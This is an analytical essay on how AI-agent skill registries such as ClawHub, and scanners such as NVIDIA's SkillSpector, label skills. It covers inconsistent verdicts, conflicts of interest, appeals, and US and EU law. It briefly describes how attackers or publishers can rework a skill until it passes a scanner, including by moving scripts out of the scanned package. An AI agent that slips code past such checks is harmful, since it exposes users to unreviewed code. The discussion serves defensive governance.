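OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans "automation built to avoid detection", in the same category as spam bots and fake engagement. Website owners would probably welcome that rule, but a company testing its own site's defences might not. Anthropic's plugin directory, by contrast, lists *Stagehand*, which runs on Browserbase and advertises stealth browsing, automatic CAPTCHA solving and residential proxies in 201 countries.

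Other reviewers objected to different things. Socket and Gen probably examined this same skill, but their pages do not name its publisher, and its contents may have changed between February and May.

| Reviewer | Date in 2026 | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 31 May | Malicious | Promotes ways around bot detection |
| Socket's *browse* (2026) | 12 February | Fail | Sends passwords and session recordings through an outside service |
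| Gen Agent Trust Hub's *browse* (2026) | 12 February | Medium risk | Runs code from a supplier that is not on Gen's trusted list |
| ClawKit | 20 February | Safety score of 3 out of 5 | Uses the network, an outside service and code execution |

Socket failed the skill but said its documentation was "not itself malware". Gen accepted that the skill's purpose was legitimate. A user who saw only the word "malicious" would probably imagine a password stealer, but none of these reviewers describes one.

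ClawHub's own labels vary too. ClawHub's *Agent Browser Stealth* lists another skill that advertises ways past bot detection as suspicious, with medium confidence. None of the 67 antivirus engines flagged a third such skill, but ClawHub rated its evasion critical because it could break websites' rules and cause account or legal problems for the user. The labels may be consistent, since the skills differ in their details, but publishers would struggle to predict which label they will get.

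ClawHub labelled gumadeiras/roku, an OpenClaw maintainer's Roku skill, suspicious because it did not properly disclose its Telegram controls. Someone had to decide how much explanation a skill needs. Better documentation might not be enough, since the skill also lacks clear limits on who can send it commands. ClawHub flagged the skill even though a maintainer wrote it, which is mildly reassuring about favouritism, though it is only one case.

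Antivirus companies have a separate category for software that is not malware but that many people would not want. Microsoft calls these programs potentially unwanted apps and lets Windows users decide whether to install them. Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists the company's criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", which include difficulty uninstalling and mostly negative user reviews. Those criteria leave much to judgement, but users can at least see from the name that a judgement is involved. ClawHub has no equivalent label. A category such as "not allowed here" would let it refuse pkiv/browse without grouping it with malware.

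### Control over rules and thresholds

NVIDIA decides which patterns SkillSpector's official releases contain, how many points each finding adds and which scores count as safe. Outsiders can propose changes, but only NVIDIA can adopt them. Some of its rules are stricter than the Agent Skills format. As of May, SkillSpector reported a medium-severity problem when a skill's code had detectable capabilities but the skill had no permissions field. The format does not require that field, so a skill could follow the format exactly and still have 10 points added to its score.

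Raising SkillSpector's limit for "safe" from 20 by a few points would probably move many skills from "caution" to "safe", even if the skills themselves didn't change. Skills that ClawHub rated clean in May scored 22.1 on average, and those it rated suspicious scored 59.3.

Users can set their own thresholds in a local copy of a scanner, but they can't change the label a registry shows to everyone else. On ClawHub, OpenClaw chooses the scanners, the reviewing model and the model's instructions. NVIDIA also has considerable influence, because its SkillSpector was the only scanner to flag 56.3% of the suspicious skills, or about 14,400. ClawHub's model might have called many of them suspicious anyway, but a change to NVIDIA's rules could plausibly affect thousands of labels.

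ClawHub staff can override the automated system. Tessl's *clawhub moderation* lists commands for rescanning a skill, withdrawing a version, lifting a hold and reversing a ban. One command, "remediate-autobans", suggests that the system bans some accounts automatically and that staff sometimes have to correct the results. The example commands include a space for a reason, which would help with a later appeal if staff share it with the publisher.

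A shared standard could in principle limit this discretion. The best-known candidate is the Agentic Skills Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OpenClaw uses the list only "as a lens" in ClawHub's reviews. Koc and colleagues also use OWASP's categories as a common vocabulary, and say their labels are not official OWASP labels.

A list of risks gives reviewers names for problems but no rule for deciding when a problem is serious enough to block a skill. In the stealth-browser case above, ClawHub filed its finding under the OWASP heading "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" but decided for itself that the finding was critical. To limit discretion, a standard would need worked examples, thresholds and a way to test whether different reviewers reach the same answer.

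Even a detailed written rule can leave a key term open to interpretation. OpenClaw's policy bans installers that download code and run it immediately "without clear reviewability", so whether an installer is allowed depends on what "clear" means. Taneja and Weber found 658 skills that had a clean ClawHub verdict and included instructions for agents to download and run code. Some of those installers may have been easy to review, so the finding does not show that ClawHub ignored its policy.

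### Scanner companies with other products to sell

A company that sells security products can gain from the flags its free scanner raises. A frightening report may lead a user to buy the paid version, and a bad rating may keep them from trying a competing product. Skill scanners often assess other security tools. Snyk's scanner, for instance, gave its highest risk rating to claw-skill-guard, a skill that checks other skills. The rating may well be fair, since security tools need extensive access, but claw-skill-guard's publisher has reason to want a reviewer who doesn't sell a competing scanner.

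Lists of trusted suppliers give established companies a less visible advantage. In its review of the browser skill, Gen reported as a medium-severity finding that no code from Browserbase's organisation came from a trusted source. This is little evidence about the code itself. Microsoft similarly warns Windows users about programs it does not recognise. Such warnings protect users from fake suppliers, but newcomers need to know how to get onto the list.

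Supplying a registry creates a different conflict of interest. NVIDIA supplies the SkillSpector scanner to ClawHub, and its staff helped write the main study of ClawHub's scanners. A critical study could embarrass both NVIDIA and its customer. Koc and colleagues did publish results unfavourable to SkillSpector, including its low detection rate among malicious verdicts. But they interpret the disagreement between scanners as a sign of specialisation, an interpretation that suits every scanner's supplier.

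Being independent of the registry or having an open licence therefore does not remove the conflict of interest. A project could reduce it by disclosing its funders and by having someone outside the company decide disputes about competitors' products. It could also require a second reviewer before calling a competitor's tool malicious, which would add little work because such cases are rare.

### Open rules and secret rules

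Publishing the rules lets the people affected check them. A publisher can run SkillSpector, find the rule that matched and argue about a particular line instead of an unexplained score. Outsiders can also find inconsistencies that they couldn't have noticed if NVIDIA had kept the weights secret. The sample report in NVIDIA's May manual gives 78 points to a skill with a script and two high-severity findings, but the manual's own weights produce 65. Elsewhere, the manual classes one of those findings as medium, which would lower the total to about 46 and change the advice from "do not install" to "caution". The sample comes from an early version, so the formula may have changed.

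Attackers can read published rules and rewrite a skill until it passes. Keeping the rules secret would slow them down, but an attacker who can submit a skill repeatedly still learns a lot from the results. Limiting repeated submissions may therefore protect a registry more than hiding the rules. Secret rules also disadvantage honest publishers, who usually have less time than attackers to experiment.

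Publishing a scanner's code reveals less about how it decides when a language model makes the decision. OpenClaw has published its ClawScan program, but the model behind most verdicts, GPT-5.5, is proprietary. The program shows which evidence the model receives, but not why it classifies one stealth browser as suspicious and another as malicious. Publishing past decisions with reasons would help more, much as court judgments show how judges apply a vague law.

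A registry could publish its policies, severity levels and general detection rules while withholding signals that reveal an ongoing investigation, such as links between a banned publisher's accounts. ClawHub comes close to this, because its code is public but its moderation records are not. But a publisher flagged on secret evidence can't easily dispute it, so those cases need a human reviewer the most.

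### What a wrongly flagged publisher can do

ClawHub's appeals process has changed quickly. In February, OpenClaw told publishers whose skills were incorrectly flagged to send an email. OpenClaw says that by May, owners could use a command to request a new scan, and some could submit an appeal explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong. Later guidance adds a form for people whose accounts ClawHub has banned or disabled. OpenClaw says moderators can lift a hold when they confirm a false alarm. None of this guidance gives a deadline for a decision, and OpenClaw does not promise a warning before it acts against obvious abuse.

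A new scan may not help if the reviewing model makes the same judgement again. Publishers can instead change the skill, but the easiest change is not always the safest. In *False positive* (iret77), the publisher of a skill called clawsy contests a suspicious flag. The publisher had moved the server code and installation scripts out of the ClawHub package, leaving only documentation and a list of required software, and now instructed users to fetch the scripts from GitHub.

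The publisher reasonably argued that the package no longer contained executable code, but users who followed the instructions would still run the scripts, which ClawHub no longer stored or scanned as part of the release. If an appeal process rewards this kind of change, skills will look cleaner but be harder to review. It would be better for the publisher to keep the scripts in the package and for ClawHub to judge them on their merits.

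Publishers face a second problem when the flag comes from an outside scanner, because ClawHub can overrule the flag but cannot correct it.

| Source of the problem | Who can correct it | What the publisher can do | When ClawHub's page changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antivirus engine | The engine's maker | Ask the maker to reconsider | After VirusTotal and ClawHub have new results |
| SkillSpector | NVIDIA | Reproduce the finding and propose a new rule | After ClawHub adopts the change and scans again |
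| ClawHub's own review | OpenClaw | Request a scan, appeal or upload a new version | After OpenClaw accepts the appeal or a new scan passes |
| An account ban | OpenClaw | Use the appeal form | After staff restore the account |

VirusTotal collects results from about 70 antivirus engines, so a publisher may have to contact several companies to dispute detections of one file. Some have a process for this, such as Malwarebytes, which accepts requests by email. Until every company responds, ClawHub may continue to display a detection that its own staff consider mistaken.

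On skills.sh, an audit can also stay public after the publisher has fixed the problem it describes. Socket's report on the browser skill covers one version of the files, so the public result will not improve until the fixed version is audited. A registry that displays outside results could help by showing when a publisher has disputed a finding and by forwarding the dispute to the scanner's maintainers. Otherwise, an honest publisher may spend weeks finding out which company is responsible.

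### Security labels in American courts

A publisher whose appeal fails might sue. The most relevant American case is *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, a dispute between two competing security software companies. Malwarebytes labeled Enigma's programs as "malicious", "threats" and potentially unwanted programs, and quarantined them on users' computers. Enigma argued that the labels were false advertising.

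Malwarebytes first relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of which protects companies that give people the technical means to block material they consider objectionable. The trial court dismissed the case on that ground, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the dismissal in 2019. IP Update's *False Advertising* (2023) explains that the court refused to protect blocking decisions driven by "anticompetitive animus", meaning a wish to harm a competitor. The ruling leaves more room for protection when a scanner's maker does not compete with the publisher.

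The trial court dismissed the case again in 2021, this time because it considered the labels opinions. Malwarebytes quoted the court's observation that users could read the company's criteria and release a program from quarantine. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision too. According to Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, a court can treat "malicious" or "threat" as a factual claim that might be false when a security company applies the label to a competitor's program, but "potentially unwanted program" is too vague to be treated that way.

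Judge Bumatay dissented from the Ninth Circuit ruling, arguing that all three labels are subjective and that the ruling would discourage security companies from warning users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' request for Supreme Court review, shares that concern in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*. The concern is reasonable, because even a company that wins must pay for years of litigation. But if every label counted as opinion, a dishonest vendor could call a rival's product malware without consequence.

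The case returned to the trial court, where Malwarebytes argued that its labels were part of how its product worked and not advertising. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* let the claims proceed. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, reports that the court thought whether the labels were advertising depended on the facts. Goldman's *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* sets out the theory behind the claim, which he finds strained, that a free trial that reports more threats frightens more people into paying, and that labelling rivals as threats also makes them less attractive. The 2023 and 2024 rulings decided only that Enigma could pursue its claims, not that the labels were false.

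Among skill scanners, a company that sells security products and calls a competitor's security skill malicious probably faces the greatest legal risk. To win a false-advertising claim, the publisher would have to show that a false statement of fact in commercial advertising misled customers, influenced their purchases and harmed the publisher. A volunteer with nothing to sell is much less likely to face such a claim, but might still face others, such as defamation. ClawHub's label on pkiv/browse, a browser-automation guide, falls somewhere between the two cases, because "malicious" sounds factual but OpenClaw does not obviously compete with the guide.

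The Enigma rulings also give scanners a reason to prefer vague words. "Suspicious", which the rulings do not address, is probably safer in court than "malicious". A true, specific statement, such as "this skill promotes ways around bot detection", would be safer still and more informative to the user than either label.

SkillSpector's Apache 2.0 licence provides the software without a warranty and limits its contributors' liability as far as the law allows. In the United States, this would make it difficult for users to pursue a claim if they were harmed by an attack that the scanner missed.

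### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) gives publishers more specific rights, but mostly against registries. It applies to services that store other people's content and serve users in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and this includes hosting registries such as ClawHub. Article 16 requires a registry to let people report illegal content electronically and to decide on their reports in a timely, diligent and objective way. Article 17 requires it to send a publisher clear and specific reasons when it removes a skill, makes it less visible or suspends the publisher's account. The reasons must state whether the registry used automated tools and how the publisher can challenge the decision.

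These two duties apply even to very small registries that host skills. A registry would almost certainly have to give reasons for a verdict that blocks downloads, but it might not have to for a "suspicious" label that leaves the skill equally visible, even if the label drives away most users.

Registries that make content public have further duties, though Article 19 exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Other registries must offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision. The Act requires them to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no deadline in days. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so an automatic rescan alone would not be enough. The publisher can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the registry.

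Article 22 requires larger platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers. National regulators grant this status to organisations with expertise, accurate reporting methods and independence from online platforms. A security research group could apply, but VirusTotal would have difficulty qualifying because it belongs to Google, which runs several such platforms. The status speeds up the handling of a report but does not decide its outcome. It covers only illegal content, so a skill that is merely poorly documented would usually fall outside it.

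An independent scanner that only publishes its own findings does not store skills on behalf of their publishers, so the Act gives publishers no right to reasons or an appeal from the scanner's maker. The position of skills.sh is less clear because Vercel publishes listings but leaves the files on GitHub, and a skill's publisher may never have opened an account with Vercel.

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) concerns the scanner as a piece of software. Companies that supply software commercially must design it securely, fix vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are exploiting. As adopted, the Act applies the reporting duty from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027. It would cover a flaw in the scanner that let a malicious skill read private files during a scan, but failing to detect a malicious skill is not in itself such a flaw.

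The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintained a community-run scanner could qualify. It would have to document a security policy, cooperate with regulators and meet some reporting duties, but it could not be fined under the Act. Volunteers who contribute code to a project they do not control have no duties under the Act.

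The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) could help some people harmed by a defective scanner. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. A supplier can't exclude this liability through a licence. The directive does not cover a publisher's lost sales, and a leak does not count as destruction of data, so a stolen password alone would not support a claim. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

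| Law | Volunteer scanner project | Small hosting registry | Company that supplies a scanner commercially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Usually none | Must handle notices and give reasons | None for its own findings, but full duties if it also runs a large registry |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None for contributors, lighter duties for a steward | Depends on whether it also supplies software commercially | Full duties for the scanner's security |
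| Product Liability Directive | Exempt if not commercial | Depends on whether it also supplies software commercially | Liable to individuals for certain kinds of damage |

These laws are largely untested on skill scanners. A court might have to decide whether a free scanner is commercial when its maker uses it to attract customers to a paid service, and how much safety a person can expect from a scanner whose manual warns that it misses attacks. A clear warning would help the supplier, but marketing that promises near-perfect detection could undermine that warning.

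### The cost of scanning and the people behind it

Running a model is fairly cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about $0.0097 for each skill and repository they checked, or $0.0021 with caching, which lets the model provider reuse parts of earlier requests. These figures are for checking the surrounding repository, not for a complete security scan. At the same rates, one pass over the 600,000 skills that Vercel reports would cost about $5,800 without caching and $1,300 with it.

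Scanning all 600,000 skills daily would cost about $2.1 million a year without caching and $460,000 with it. A registry could save most of that by checking only new or changed skills, but it would then miss changes on the websites that skills link to. Holzbauer and colleagues limited how much of each repository the model read, so a more thorough check would cost more.

Human labor costs far more than model use. In the earlier example of 10,000 skills, the scanner raised about 1,900 false alarms, which would take a reviewer about 317 hours to examine. At an assumed $50 an hour, that review would cost nearly $16,000, compared with $97 to run the repository check on all 10,000 skills. Maintainers must also update rules, investigate new attacks and answer appeals. A project that budgets only for model use will probably neglect reviews and appeals, which matter most to wrongly flagged publishers.

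SkillSpector's users pay for the model themselves. This saves NVIDIA money, but people who can't pay may turn off the model and get a weaker scan. A community-run scanner could instead ask a sponsor for free model access. However, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that switching models can change a scanner's accuracy drastically, so the scanner would depend on its sponsor for accuracy as well as money. Several smaller sponsors would be safer than one, particularly if none of them could choose the scanner's rules.

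### Google's App Defense Alliance as a precedent

In November 2019, Google founded the App Defense Alliance with three competing mobile security companies, ESET, Lookout and Zimperium. Google connected their scanners to its Play Protect system so that they could examine apps waiting for publication in its app store and report what they found. Google kept the final decision on whether to publish an app.

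On ClawHub, too, outside scanners provide evidence and OpenClaw issues the verdict. Publishers therefore have one place to appeal, even when several companies contributed to the decision. But users have little protection from the store's bias, since the outside companies cannot force it to remove a popular app or restore one it wrongly rejected.

In 2023 the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and Meta and Microsoft joined Google on its steering committee. Its work now includes common security standards and assessments for apps. A similar body for skills could maintain shared rules and test cases while each registry kept its own policy on matters such as stealth browsing. It could also pass confirmed reports between registries, so that a malicious skill removed from one did not stay available on another.

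The precedent is limited because Google already had a large security team and a business that could pay for reviews before it invited outside companies to take part. Android also confines each app separately, whereas the main agents let skills share the same permissions. A skills alliance would have less protection when its scanners missed something, and its smaller registries would need help paying for reviewers as well as scans.
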